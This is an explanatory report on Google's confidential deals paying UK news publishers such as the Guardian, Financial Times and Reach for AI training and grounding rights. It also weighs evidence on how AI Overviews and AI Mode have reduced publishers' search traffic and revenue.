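# Google's AI content deals with UK news publishers

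## How did UK publishers come to depend on Google, and what has AI changed?

Google is paying British news publishers for wider rights to use their journalism in its artificial intelligence (AI) products. On 4 August 2026 the trade title Press Gazette reported that Google was confidentially offering such deals to most major UK news publishers, and that many were signing. Ponsford (2026), in *The prisoner's dilemma*, wrote that publishers complain about Google at industry conferences and mostly agree there that they must bargain together, but then sign individually. The title refers to a game theory puzzle in which two people who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The contracts give Google access to a publisher's articles for training AI models and answering searches, in return for cash and a little traffic. The Guardian and the Financial Times had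 already signed, and Ponsford asked whether publishers were putting short-term revenue and traffic ahead of the long-term health of the news industry.

The complaints are hard to understand without knowing that, under the older arrangement, Google paid nothing for the articles it copied and publishers were mostly content.

### Copies in exchange for readers

Google Search works from copies of web pages. An automated program called Googlebot follows links across the web and downloads the text, images and video it finds, a process Google calls crawling. In the next stage, indexing, Google analyses each page to work out what it is about and whether it duplicates another page, and may store the results in a large database called the index. When somebody types a query, Google searches the index for matches and ranks them by hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location and language. Google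 says in its guide to how Search works that sites cannot pay to rank higher.

Publishers put up with the copying because Google's search results sent people back to them. Jessie Willms, co-founder of a newsletter about search for newsrooms, described the bargain in CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) as all of a publisher's content in return for "visibility on the most valuable place on the internet". Newsrooms reorganised to win more of these visits, known as referral traffic. They hired search engine optimisation (SEO) editors, who track changes in Google's ranking and write headlines and page descriptions to suit it.

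A visit can earn a publisher money in two ways. The first is advertising. When a page opens, each advertising slot sends out a request for an advert, and advertisers bid for the space, usually in an automated auction. One page view brings in very little, so a publisher that relies on advertising needs a great many of them. Fewer visits mean fewer slots to sell. PPC Land reported that ad requests from UK publishers in the Ozone advertising network fell by about 40% in the year to spring 2026. The second, slower way is through payments from readers. People who keep arriving from Google may register, reach a paywall or see an appeal for support, and a few eventually pay. In the UK, 10% of people pay for online news, according to Egan, writing for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism.

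Egan's figures also help explain why publishers had so few alternatives to Google. Over 12 years, the share of people in the UK who get news from print fell from 59% to 12%, and the share who get it from television fell from 79% to 48%. The audience had moved online, where most people used Google to search.

### Google's weight in the UK

In April 2026 Google's platforms drew 36 billion page views in the UK, 31% more than a year before. Ponsford notes that this is more than the next 24 biggest website owners combined. Page views somewhat overstate a search engine's lead, since every search counts as one. Measured by time spent, Google's parent company Alphabet was only slightly ahead of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. *Biggest UK website owners* (Brooker, 2026), which uses data from the measurement service Ipsos iris, put Alphabet at 122 billion minutes that month, including YouTube,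 and Meta at 117 billion. Publishers were far behind both companies. The BBC, the only publisher in the top ten, had 9.4 billion minutes, and Mail Metro Media, the next biggest news publisher, had 1.4 billion.

The advertising figures are even more lopsided. Ponsford (2026), in *Google, Meta and Amazon took two thirds of £46bn UK 2025 adspend*, estimated Google's UK advertising income for 2025 at £21.5bn, or 46% of all UK advertising spending. Google does not supply this number. Press Gazette started with the industry's estimate for all search advertising (£17.9bn) and attributed 91% of it to Google, matching its share of UK searches. It then added £3bn for YouTube and £2.2bn for Google's advertising technology, assuming that those businesses are as large relative to search in Britain as they are worldwide. Even if the total is off by a fair amount, Google still receives a large share of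 UK advertising spending.

Ponsford's August article compared that figure with £1.1bn in advertising revenue for news and magazine publishers. But £1.1bn matches the revenue of newspapers alone, with £695m for national titles and £412m for regional ones. Magazines took another £445m, bringing the sector's total to about £1.6bn, as in Ponsford's April analysis. In 2007 newspapers and magazines took £7.1bn of a £17bn advertising market. Their share has since fallen from more than two fifths to about 3%, and most of that fall came before AI-written search results appeared. By then, publishers had already lost most of their advertising and relied on Google for many of the readers they could still sell to advertisers.

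### One question, three kinds of search

Suppose a water company in Kent announces a hosepipe ban, and somebody there searches for "hosepipe ban rules".

Ordinary search returns a list of links. The water company's own page may come first, then perhaps the BBC, a local newspaper and a national one, each with a headline and a line or two of text. The searcher clicks on one, and its publisher gets a visit. If the article leaves out the size of the fine, the searcher goes back to the list and visits another site.

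AI Overviews, which Google introduced in 2024, place a written summary above that list. Google's systems first retrieve relevant, recent pages from the index. A language model then uses those pages to write a few sentences on when the ban begins, what it forbids and what the fine is, with links to supporting pages. Google's *AI features and your website* describes the feature as a quick way to get the gist of a complicated question and a starting point for further reading. A searcher who wanted only the gist no longer needs to click through to the local paper's article, even though that article may have supplied the date and the fine.

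AI Mode goes further, because it replaces the list with a full conversational answer. It uses a technique that Google calls query fan-out, in which the model writes several related searches and runs them at once. In its guide to these features for site owners, Google gives the example of a person who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, which might set off searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. In the Kent case, the model might look up car washing, exemptions for disabled gardeners and when the ban is likely to end. Each of those could once have been a separate search, with its own list of links and another chance for a publisher to get a visit. Now one answer can cover them all, and the searcher can ask AI Mode any further questions instead of looking for a newspaper article.

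A similar change has begun in Google Discover, the feed of suggested articles that Google shows on phones without a search. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* that Google had started sporadically replacing publishers' links there with AI-written posts of about two sentences, followed by the logos of the outlets they cite. Nicola Agius, who runs search and Discover strategy at the newspaper group Reach, found one such post that grouped 14 publishers' stories about Jennifer Lopez at an Ariana Grande concert. Readers could open only the main story, from People magazine. The stories took different angles, and Agius would have liked to read more than one.

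Google said in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, a post of 3 June 2026, that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users worldwide and AI Mode more than one billion. On the October results call, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that Google was merging both with traditional Search into one experience, and that queries in AI Mode run about three times as long as traditional ones, according to Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*.

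Google disputes that its AI features deprive websites of traffic. It has added more links inside the answers, previews of the sites behind them, and labels for publications to which the searcher subscribes. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that AI features now send "billions of clicks to websites every week". That may well be true, but publishers could still be losing traffic. A few billion clicks across 2.5 billion users could be as little as one or two per person per week, and Pichai did not say how many clicks the same searches would have produced from a plain list of links. The clicks also may not go to news sites. Visits to British news sites fell by 26% in a year, according to Press Gazette figures that TechCentral.ie reported.

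### Publishers that need volume and publishers that need subscribers

Lost clicks cost some publishers far more than others. Reach, which owns the Mirror, the Express and many regional titles, gives most of its journalism away and sells advertising around it. The Daily Mail built its website on the same model. These businesses lose income with every lost visit, and AI summaries can replace much of what they publish to attract searches, such as hosepipe rules or the time a programme starts. In its guide, Google tells sites to write from first-hand experience and avoid "commodity" content that anyone could have produced. The advice is sensible, but it is hard on newsrooms that rely on income from commodity pages to pay their reporters.

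Brooker reports that digital advertising revenue at DMGT, the Mail's owner, fell by 15% in the year to September 2025, and that the company attributed this partly to AI Overviews. The Mail's monthly UK audience was down by a fifth in April 2026, though a change of web address from .co.uk to .com makes that comparison less reliable. The company now emphasises that more than 60% of its audience comes to it directly, and it wants more of those readers to subscribe. Sky News also plans to offer subscriptions, according to the Reuters Institute.

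The Financial Times charges for access, while the Guardian is free to read and asks readers for money. Ponsford describes both as depending largely on reader revenue rather than on advertising and high traffic. They still need new readers to find them, and the Guardian also sells advertising. But a reader who already pays tends to come back without Google's help, and when such a publisher misses a search visit, it loses only a small chance of a new subscriber and a few advert views. A payment from Google can therefore be close to extra income for the Guardian or the Financial Times, while a publisher like Reach has to set the same payment against a loss that may be larger.

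### Training and grounding

A publisher could not simply tell Google to stop using its articles in AI Overviews, because Google's AI features used the same copy that Googlebot made for the search index. Both the contracts and the UK's new regulation depend on the difference between two uses of that copy.

Training an AI model means using text to set its parameters, the very large set of numbers that determines what it will write. The training process adjusts these numbers a little at a time to improve the model's predictions across an enormous body of text. Each article's contribution is mixed with everything else in the parameters and cannot readily be removed. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, accepts this in its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*. It expects Google to keep a publisher's pages out of future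 training on request, but does not require Google to remove what a model has already learned from them. The CMA also counts fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular job, as training.

Grounding happens when somebody asks a question. Google fetches current pages and the model bases its answer on them, as in the hosepipe example. A model that finished training in the spring has no information about a ban announced in July unless it is given a page that reports it. News is therefore very important for grounding, and whatever bargaining power a publisher has comes more from its future articles than from its archive. Site owners can also withdraw from grounding through a new setting, Google's *Search generative AI control*, and a site that opts out should drop out of the AI answers within a few days. The setting does not affect training, for which Google has a separate control,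 Google-Extended.

In 2024 the Financial Times and Google argued before a House of Lords committee about what Google-Extended covered. The newspaper wrote that it covered only training, and that a publisher could avoid grounding only by leaving Google Search altogether. Google's *Response to Financial Times letter of 18th October* (2024) called this inaccurate, saying that Google-Extended also kept pages out of grounding in the Gemini apps, its chatbot, and in its tools for software developers. Google's argument was stronger on those products. For AI Overviews, however, it could offer only its existing controls on how much of a page Search may show, which also applied to the publisher's ordinary results. A newspaper could keep its words out of the summary by making its own listing less informative, but few would choose to do so while they relied on that listing for readers.

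In June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers refuse both uses without losing their place in ordinary search results. In the contracts that Ponsford described, Google asks publishers to allow both uses.

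## What do the deals say, and who has signed them?

The contracts are confidential, and neither Google nor any publisher has released one. Google describes the programme in general terms, and the publishers that have announced deals add little detail. More specific accounts of the terms come from unnamed people who talked to journalists.

On 25 June 2026 The Information, an American technology news site, reported from one unnamed source that Google was asking publishers for broad rights over their content as a condition of joining its News AI pilot, which includes the British deals. Those rights could include using the content to train AI, according to the summary in PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*. MediaPost published a similar story, *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026), a day later. In August Ponsford reported on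 the contracts on offer in Britain. The article introduces several of the terms with "Press Gazette understands", a phrase journalists use for information from people they will not name.

| Term | Who has described it |
|---|---|
| Payment for "enhanced content rights", specialised delivery and experimental AI features | Google, on the record |
| Access to articles for training, grounding and AI Mode | Ponsford, without naming a source; The Information also reported training rights, from one unnamed source |
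| A term of two years | Ponsford ("Press Gazette understands") |
| Take-it-or-leave-it presentation | Ponsford ("Press Gazette understands") |
| Non-disclosure agreement and no-sue clause | Ponsford ("Press Gazette understands") |
| Exit at 90 days' notice | One major publisher, speaking to Ponsford without being named |

### What Google may do with the articles

Google says it needs no permission to train on public web pages, at least in the United States. It called this use "legally protected" in a policy paper covered by Brooker (2026) in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*. In the same policy paper, Google argued that AI developers should still let site owners refuse through robots.txt, a website's file of instructions for crawlers, and cited its own Google-Extended control as an example.

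A company that thinks it is already allowed to train on a newspaper's articles still has reasons to get permission in a contract. The policy paper is about America, and a British publisher's consent removes any doubt about whether training on its articles is legal in Britain. Consent might also let Google use articles that a publisher had withheld through Google-Extended, although neither side has explained how the contracts affect that control. One publisher told Ponsford that Google was at least talking to publishers and trying to establish a legal basis for AI scraping, while other AI companies took content without asking.

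A two-year training licence is in effect permanent for any article that Google uses in those two years, because Google's models keep what they have learned after the payments to the publisher stop. The exception would be if the contracts oblige Google to retire those models, which would be surprising.

Permission for grounding is easier to withdraw. A publisher that ends its contract can then opt out under the CMA's rule, and Google can't use its new articles for grounding. Whether a publisher can opt out during the contract is less clear. The Guardian and the Financial Times signed before the CMA made that rule, when Google could ground AI Overviews in their articles without paying, so they had little to lose on this point by signing. Reach signed four months after the rule, when British publishers could refuse permission for grounding.

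AI Mode is an odd third item on the list because it is a product rather than a use, and it already works by grounding. Google may want to name it because a full written answer can draw on more of an article than the line or two beneath a search link, though this is a guess. Ponsford's list does not include AI Overviews, but the publisher that mentioned the 90-day exit was weighing Google's payment against the traffic it had lost to them.

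### Two years, or 90 days

A two-year contract gives a publisher a known sum to include in two annual budgets and secures Google's supply of articles for the same period. If every contract lasts two years and began when the deal became public, the Guardian's will end in December 2027, the Financial Times's in February 2028 and Reach's in October 2028. Publishers that wanted to renegotiate together would first have to work around these different end dates.

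The exit clause makes the commitment much lighter, because a publisher that signed would not have to stay in the deal until 2028. It could watch its traffic for six months and leave if the deal looked poor, or if a court or regulator had meanwhile strengthened its bargaining position. It would then lose the payments, and it could not undo any training already done.

This account is based on one publisher's remark, and other contracts may differ. It is also unclear whether Google can end a deal on the same three months' notice. If Google can, a publisher's income is secure for only three months at a time, and hiring reporters because of a two-year deal is risky.

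### No haggling, or not much

Take-it-or-leave-it terms might suit a small publisher because they save legal fees, but they prevent publishers from selling grounding rights without training rights. Jason Kint, chief executive of Digital Content Next, an American trade body for online publishers, told Ponsford that Google was trying to "bundle rights into larger deals" because paying everybody for content licences would hurt its margins. Kint speaks for publishers and has an interest in a higher price, but his description fits the reported terms, in which a single payment covers several rights without pricing them separately.

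The Financial Times, by contrast, seems to have negotiated its terms, judging by how its chief executive, Jon Slade, described the deal. Announcing it at a London conference on 11 February 2026, he called the process "a long road" and thanked Google for recognising "the things that matter to us in a licensing arrangement" (Tobitt, 2026, *Google promises 'more focused deals' with news publishers*). At the same event Sulina Connal, who runs Google's news and book partnerships in Europe, said the company was testing different kinds of deal and planned both "a slightly more scaled approach" and some more focused agreements. Google may have negotiated with its first partners and then offered the rest a standard form, in which case both accounts would be true.

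### Silence and lawsuits

A non-disclosure agreement stops a publisher from revealing what it agreed to. This gives Google an advantage, because it knows the terms of every contract while each publisher knows only its own. A regional newspaper group considering an offer cannot find out from the Guardian whether it got a better one. Secrecy has some value for publishers too, because a newspaper that has sold its articles to Google cheaply will not want OpenAI to know the price when they negotiate.

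The no-sue clause is harder to assess because its effect depends on its wording, which nobody has disclosed. Under a narrow clause covering only the uses that Google now pays for, the publisher would give up almost nothing, since it could hardly sue over copying it had permitted. A broad clause might also release Google from claims over everything it copied before the contract began, which would be a much larger concession, particularly if it still applied after the publisher left the deal. One source with close knowledge of Google told Ponsford that "no-sue deals" was a more accurate name for the whole arrangement. That description suggests a broad clause, but it comes from one person, not from the text of a contract.

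### What Google calls it

Google launched the pilot on 10 December 2025 with a post by two of its vice-presidents, Robby Stein of Search and Jaffer Zaidi of news partnerships. In *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, Stein and Zaidi (2025) wrote that Google pays for "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs". The phrase describes all of the company's commercial partnerships, which by then covered more than 3,000 publications, platforms and content providers in over 50 countries. The post's next paragraph introduces the pilot as a way to explore how AI can "help drive more engaged audiences".

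Display rights let Google show more of an article than it otherwise would, such as a summary in place of a headline and a line of text. An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one computer system requests data from another. With an API, Google can receive each article, already labelled, directly from the publisher's system soon after publication, without sending Googlebot to look for it. If a newspaper has a paywall, the API could also carry text that the open web page does not show.

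Google's wording has since become broader. In August its spokesperson told Ponsford that the programme pays for enhanced content rights and specialised delivery, and enables experimental AI features. In October the company said it was paying publications for the delivery and use of their content to develop new AI features, according to MediaPost's *Google Finds Links To Expand News Pilot Beyond 400 Publications* (2026). A right to "use" an article in developing AI features could well include training, which a right to display it does not obviously include, although Google's public descriptions avoid the word "training". The contracts may not have changed between December and October, and Google may only have begun to describe them more fully.

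Ponsford (2025), in *Google announces AI deals with publishers*, noted that at the launch Google also left out the word "licensing", which OpenAI and Microsoft had used to describe their payments to publishers. The omission probably means little. Slade spoke of licensing two months later, and Google's *The U.K.’s biggest and most local publishers join Showcase* had already called an agreement with DMGT, the Daily Mail's owner, a "licensing deal". That agreement was part of News Showcase, Google's older programme of payments to publishers.

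### The features that readers can see

In December 2026 Google added a help page for publishers called "About Google News GAI features and publisher partnerships", where GAI stands for generative AI. *Google News GAI Features* (Schwartz, 2026) covers the three features described on the page. All three are in Google News, the company's separate news site and app, not on the main search page.

Google began testing two of them, story previews and audio briefings, when it launched the pilot. If the local Kent paper that reported the hosepipe ban had joined, a reader who opened its Google News page on a computer would see a short AI-written overview of the article at the top, with its main points and a link to the full text. Google chooses popular articles to preview. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google News AI-Powered Article Overviews Go Live For Some Publishers* (2025) reported that the previews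 were live for some publishers within two days of the launch.

Audio briefings have their own tab in the Google News app where Google offers them, and present the day's stories in a conversational style. A briefing can cover a story at more length when it comes from a participating publisher, and the app links to the articles cited. The third feature, multimedia cards, appears in the app's "For You" feed. Each card combines a report's main points with pictures and AI-generated infographics, and carries the publisher's branding and a link.

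Google says the previews give people more context before they click. Some people may learn enough from a preview that they don't click, which is also the complaint about AI Overviews. The effect is probably much smaller here, since readers see a preview only if they visit a particular publisher's page inside Google News.

These features would need little of the reported contract. To write a preview, a trained model needs only the article and an instruction to summarise it. Google might want to fine-tune a model for the job, but the three features, as publicly described, do not require a general right to train. They do not involve AI Mode either. If Ponsford and The Information are right about the terms, publishers are granting rights for uses well beyond the experiments Google has shown publicly.

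According to PYMNTS's summary of The Information's report, the pilot's article overviews appear in the Gemini chatbot as well as Google News. Stein and Zaidi mentioned only Google News for that feature. They separately listed Google's news partners for Gemini, including the Associated Press, which supplies real-time information for the chatbot's answers.

Google has another payment scheme that is easy to confuse with the pilot. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*, published in September 2026, describes a trial in which Google pays roughly 100 digital publishers according to how much their content contributes to AI answers. None of the three UK announcements links the publisher to this trial.

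### From 20 outlets to more than 400

In July 2025 Google planned to start with about 20 national news outlets, according to an unnamed person at one of the organisations it had approached, cited in Bloomberg Law's *Google in Licensing Talks With News Groups, Following AI Rivals* (2025). At the December launch Google named nine outlets, "among others". By early August 2026 more than 200 publications had signed up worldwide, a Google spokesperson told Ponsford. On 15 October the total passed 400, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us* (2026).

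The total roughly doubled in ten weeks, but Google counts publications rather than companies, so one deal with a group that has dozens of local titles can add dozens to the total. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many publishers signed that autumn.

Three UK publishers have signed publicly:

- The Guardian was among the nine partners that Google named on 10 December 2025.
- The Financial Times announced its deal on 11 February 2026.
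- Reach announced a deal for its UK and Irish titles in October 2026, and the trade magazine InPublishing reported it on the 13th.

The Financial Times signed eight months before October, but Reuters' *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026) and Schwartz both included it among the publishers joining that month. Google's October list evidently mixed new partners with existing ones.

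The real number of British signatories is probably higher. In August, when only two of these deals were public, Ponsford described the Guardian and the Financial Times as "among" the major UK brands to have signed. The publisher that mentioned the 90-day exit was also planning to sign. Kint said Google was offering the contracts to all its Showcase partners in the UK, which have included DMGT and the Independent Community News Network, which represents small local publishers. Both have therefore probably received an offer, but there is no public evidence that either has accepted.

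### The three British announcements

Google revealed that the Guardian was in the pilot by listing it in a post, which gave no terms for any individual partner. Slade, the Financial Times chief executive, who had just signed a deal, gave more detail, saying the newspaper was "licensing FT journalism into a series of AI pilot projects". But Slade did not say what the projects were, and told the conference, "We don't yet know precisely where this will take us." This means the newspaper agreed to supply its journalism before it knew how Google would use it.

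Of the three, Reach has the most to lose when readers stop clicking. In March 2026 its chief executive, Piers North, described its approach to AI as a mixture of courtship and courts. Tobitt (2026), in *Reach CEO Piers North says AI approach ‘mixture of courtship and courts’*, reported that Reach's traffic from Google Discover had fallen by almost half in the second half of 2025. Revenue for the year fell 4% to £518.4m, though profit rose 2% to £104.7m. Seven months later Reach signed a deal with Google. If the contract contains the no-sue clause that Ponsford described, Reach has also limited its ability to sue, but neither company has said so.

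In the October announcement, North cited Reach's real-time reporting, local knowledge and archives, and said the company was "pleased to work with those companies who recognise this value". Hayley Cochrane, Google's director of news partnerships for the UK and Northern Europe, said Google would "pay for enhanced content rights" and test AI features. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content*, noted that the two companies did not disclose the payment, the length of the contract, the titles covered, the features to be tested or how Google would measure the experiments. They also did not mention AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini.

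North's emphasis on the archive is odd if Reach has sold only previews of today's stories. Decades of old articles are of limited use for a daily audio briefing, but they are useful for training AI models. North may only have been praising the company's assets, though.

### CNN says it is being paid, and little else

The American broadcaster CNN announced its own agreement with Google on 15 October. Its press release, reprinted in Editor and Publisher's *CNN announces AI partnership with Google*, describes a "strategic multi-year partnership" in which CNN provides "enhanced content rights enabling experimental features in Google products". Sam Felix, who runs CNN's partnerships, said the network would receive compensation for the "delivery and use" of its intellectual property in AI products.

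Those words could equally describe a contract that let Google train its models on everything CNN has ever published or one for a few audio summaries in Google News. Katz (2026) noted in *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google* that CNN did not disclose the sum, name the Google products that would use its reporting or say whether the agreement included training rights.

The omission of training doesn't show whether CNN's contract allows it. CNN told Reuters that the deal was in line with its strategy to protect its intellectual property, so it would have good reason to publicise a contract that excluded training, but a non-disclosure agreement could prevent it from saying either way. The phrase "enhanced content rights" also appears in the Reach announcement two days earlier and in Google's statement to Ponsford in August. Outsiders can't tell from this shared wording whether the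 American broadcaster and the British newspaper group have sold the same rights.

### Will publishers that refuse lose their Showcase money?

The Information reported in June that publishers that stay out of the pilot will eventually lose the fee they get for appearing in Google News, because Google plans to end that programme. The programme appears to be News Showcase, which already pays many British publishers an annual fee. The claim came from the same single unnamed source as the report on training rights.

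Google told The Information, according to PYMNTS, that it had been expanding its partnerships through the pilot as people's news preferences changed. The reported reply did not mention the fee. In August, Press Gazette asked Google whether AI deals were replacing Showcase deals. A spokesperson said the company continues to work with publishers through Showcase and to "renew Showcase agreements", and that the programme had 2,800 publications in 33 countries.

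The two statements could both be true. Google could be renewing contracts in August 2026 and still intend to close the programme in 2027 or 2028, which would fit the word "eventually" in the June report. The spokesperson did not promise that Showcase would continue, and said nothing specific about Britain or about publishers that turn down the AI contract. Google might be renewing Showcase only for short periods, or only in countries where it has no AI deal to offer. Google might also have no plan to close Showcase, in which case The Information's source was mistaken or Google has since changed its mind.

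The December help page is slightly better news for Showcase partners. Schwartz reported that it lists Showcase alongside the News AI pilot as a source of the journalism behind Google's AI features. Google is unlikely to have written that about a programme it was about to close. But the page also shows that the two programmes have begun to overlap. If Showcase content already feeds AI features in Google News, Google could easily merge the old contracts into the new ones as they expire.

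Ponsford's article treats the link between the AI deal and Showcase funding as real, describing access for AI training as "the price of continuing financial support". Kint was more conditional, telling Ponsford that if a publisher had budgeted for Showcase income and lost it by refusing the new deal, it would probably have to lay off journalists. The clearest test would be what happens when a British publisher that turned down the AI contract reaches the end of its Showcase agreement. No such case has become public, so publishers deciding now have to guess whether refusing would cost them only the new money or their Showcase income as well.

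## Does the money make up for the traffic publishers are losing?

The money almost certainly doesn't make up for the traffic Reach is losing. The company earned £128.9m in digital revenue in 2025, and that revenue fell by more than a tenth in the first half of 2026. The only reported payments to British publishers under the AI deals are in the single-figure millions a year. Reach could still have been right to sign, because a publisher that turns Google down keeps losing readers without being paid. How many more it would lose depends on what caused the decline, and the evidence on that is less clear than either side suggests.

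### A forecast built on one spring

In July 2026 the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body, forecast that page views from Google to leading UK publishers would halve by the third quarter of 2027. The AOP had commissioned DJB Strategies to analyse six months of traffic to eight large publishing groups, which had 147 domains and 10.8 billion page views between them. The sample excluded rarely read pages but covered about 80% of the groups' traffic. Reeves (2026) presented the results for the AOP in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*.

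The study measured only one quarterly change, a 7.1% fall in visits from Google's unpaid search results between the first and second quarters of 2025. The forecast assumes the same percentage fall in every later quarter, so that 100 visits become 93, then 86, and after ten quarters about 48. Reeves acknowledges that the halving depends on the trend continuing, and thinks the decline could well speed up as Google promotes AI Mode. But one quarterly change is a weak basis for a two-year forecast. Visits to travel articles rose by 22% over the same period and visits to sports articles by 37%, probably more because of summer holidays and the sporting calendar than because of Google. A comparison with spring 2024 would have removed such seasonal swings.

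The AOP speaks for publishers, who have a stronger case with regulators and AI companies if people believe their traffic is collapsing. That is a reason to be careful with the forecast, which made the headline, but not to doubt the 7.1% figure, which comes from real traffic data.

News publishers' search visits fell by about 5% in the quarter, less than the average, while those of consumer and business-to-business publishers fell by 18%. Reeves attributes the difference to Google being more cautious about putting AI Overviews on news searches. If the 5% fall repeated every quarter, news publishers would have lost about 40% of their search visits by the third quarter of 2027 and half of them by the third quarter of 2028. This slower decline is the more relevant one because Google's deals are with news publishers.

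The breakdown by type of article is better evidence about AI than the headline figure. Visits to guides and how-to articles fell by more than 20%. Straight reporting, which brought in more visits than everything else combined, fell by 4%, while opinion pieces gained 4% and interviews 1%. An AI summary can replace a page on how long to roast a chicken, but somebody looking for a particular columnist still has to visit the newspaper. A general drift away from Google would not obviously produce that pattern. Some of the fall in how-to articles may be seasonal, though. Those on finance and business lost 52% of their search visits, and Britain's deadline for online tax returns is at the end of January.

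More recent figures suggest the AOP's forecast may have been too mild. Chartbeat, which measures traffic for news sites, found that Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, as Abu-Fadel reported in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (2026). The AOP's rate would have produced a fall of about 25% over a year. Chartbeat also said the decline was twice as steep as in the previous year. If that means a fall of about 20% followed by one of 40%, these publishers lost about half their search visits in two years. Chartbeat's clients are spread around the world, so British news sites may have done better or worse.

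Little has replaced the lost visits. Chartbeat's figures in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) show that referrals from ChatGPT more than tripled during 2025, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views. Google sends far more traffic, even after the decline. In *Google may buy publishers time* (2026), Buttle expects it to be an important source of traffic for years, which it could be even with half as many visits.

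### What happened at Reach

Reach's figures show how lost visits turn into lost revenue. In 2025 the losses came mainly from Google Discover, which had become the company's biggest source of referrals the year before. Tobitt reported in *Plunging Google Discover traffic hits Reach digital revenue* (2026) that Discover traffic fell by 46% in the second half of 2025. Reach's total page views rose by 6% in the first half of the year and fell by 8% in the second. Digital revenue fell by only 0.9% over the whole year, but "indirect" revenue, which comes from automated advertising and social media platforms, went from being up 11.8% in the first quarter to down 8.4% in the fourth.

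Piers North, Reach's chief executive, said its search traffic was "relatively stable". That makes AI Overviews a weak explanation for Reach's bad year, because they appear in search and the losses came from Discover. North told Tobitt that Reach did not know why Discover had sent fewer readers, "because we don't get to see the workings out", but he loosely connected the fall with Google's reorganisation around AI. A more ordinary explanation is that Discover had begun to show less news. Marfeel, a newsroom analytics company, found that YouTube videos and posts from X seemed to be taking places that had gone to news publishers.

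Things got much worse for Reach in 2026. Its digital revenue fell by 8.1% in the first quarter, which it attributed to "materially lower" referrals, mainly from Google, according to Cutler (2026), in *Reach cautious on digital revenue outlook after quarterly sales fall*. In the second quarter the fall was 14.5%. Over the six months, digital revenue dropped by £6.9m, or 11.4%, from £61.1m to £54.2m, according to its half-year report (Reach, 2026). Referrals from Google were down 55% and page views on Reach's sites were down 40%, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Reach moves away from 'volume' as traffic, revenue and share price plunge*.

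Reach's digital revenue fell by about 11% while its page views fell by 40%. Reach says this is because it has moved towards video and larger advertisers, and because its revenue per thousand page views rose by 49%. That figure slightly overstates the improvement. Dividing all of Reach's digital revenue by its page views gives a rise of 48%, so the 49% probably includes money earned on Facebook and other platforms, which doesn't depend on page views. Still, the page views that Reach lost were evidently worth less than the average.

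Reach's print revenue also fell by £16.1m in the same six months, more than twice as much as its digital revenue did. No change to Google Search would bring that print revenue back.

Other publishers have had a better year. A quarterly survey of 13 UK publishers by the AOP and Deloitte found that their total digital revenue fell by 4.55% in the first quarter of 2026, after a year of growth. Yet 62% of them, which must mean eight publishers, reported growth (Tobitt, *'First tremors' of AI earthquake showing in digital revenue hit*, 2026). The AOP concluded that a vulnerable minority was taking the heaviest losses. Reach's revenue was falling nearly twice as fast as the survey total, so a publisher that is still growing might find a payment generous even if it looks small beside Reach's losses.

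### How much of the loss did AI Overviews cause?

A newspaper at the top of Google's results seems to lose about half its clicks from search when an AI Overview appears above it. In July 2026, the first unpaid result got 20.02% of clicks without an AI Overview and 9.69% with one, according to *Google pays some news publishers as AI-generated results dominate search* (Keys, 2026). For the second result, the figures were 10.36% and 3.69%. The data comes from Advanced Web Ranking, a company that tracks search results and collects about a million desktop results pages and 750,000 mobile ones in the United States each month.

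But the two percentages come from different searches. Google shows a summary when it expects one to be useful, which is more likely when someone searches for "hosepipe ban rules" than when they type "Daily Mirror" to reach the Mirror's website. Nearly everyone who types the newspaper's name will click the first result. People with a quick factual question may click less often even without a summary, because the text under a link sometimes answers it. So some of the gap would exist without AI Overviews.

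The summaries also appeared on only 43% of the desktop pages in the sample. If AI Overviews caused the whole gap, and the two click rates held across those pages, the first result's average click rate would be about 15.6%. That is 22% lower than the 20% expected without AI Overviews. The 52% drop that publishers quote applies only to the affected searches, not to all their search traffic.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,065 people who used Chrome on desktop computers. It used random assignment to separate the effect of AI Overviews from the effect of what people searched for. When an AI Overview appeared, clicks on unpaid results fell by 39.8% and searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%, PPC Land reported. Clicks on adverts stayed about the same.

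This is the strongest evidence that AI Overviews themselves reduce visits to websites, but it has limits when applied to the British press. The participants used desktop computers, whereas many people read news on phones, and the result covers websites in general. If Google shows summaries less often for news searches, as Reeves believes, a newspaper's total loss of traffic will be smaller than a recipe site's.

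Research on whole websites finds smaller drops in traffic, as expected, since most sites have readers who never saw a summary. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites an estimate that AI Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Zhao's study of news publishers, which PPC Land covered, used the 100 biggest retail sites as a comparison group to allow for changes that affected the whole web. It found that news traffic fell by about 13% relative to retail after August 2024. News traffic had been broadly stable until mid-2023, even after ChatGPT came out, and this delay suggests that readers switching to AI doesn't fully explain the decline.

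Publishers' own submissions tend to contain the largest figures. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the CMA that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That was the worst case, and DMG Media was asking a regulator to act. Digiday reported that when Digital Content Next, the American trade body, surveyed 19 of its members in 2025, most had lost between 1% and 25% of their search traffic. That survey also came from the publishers' side, and it was done before the steepest part of the decline.

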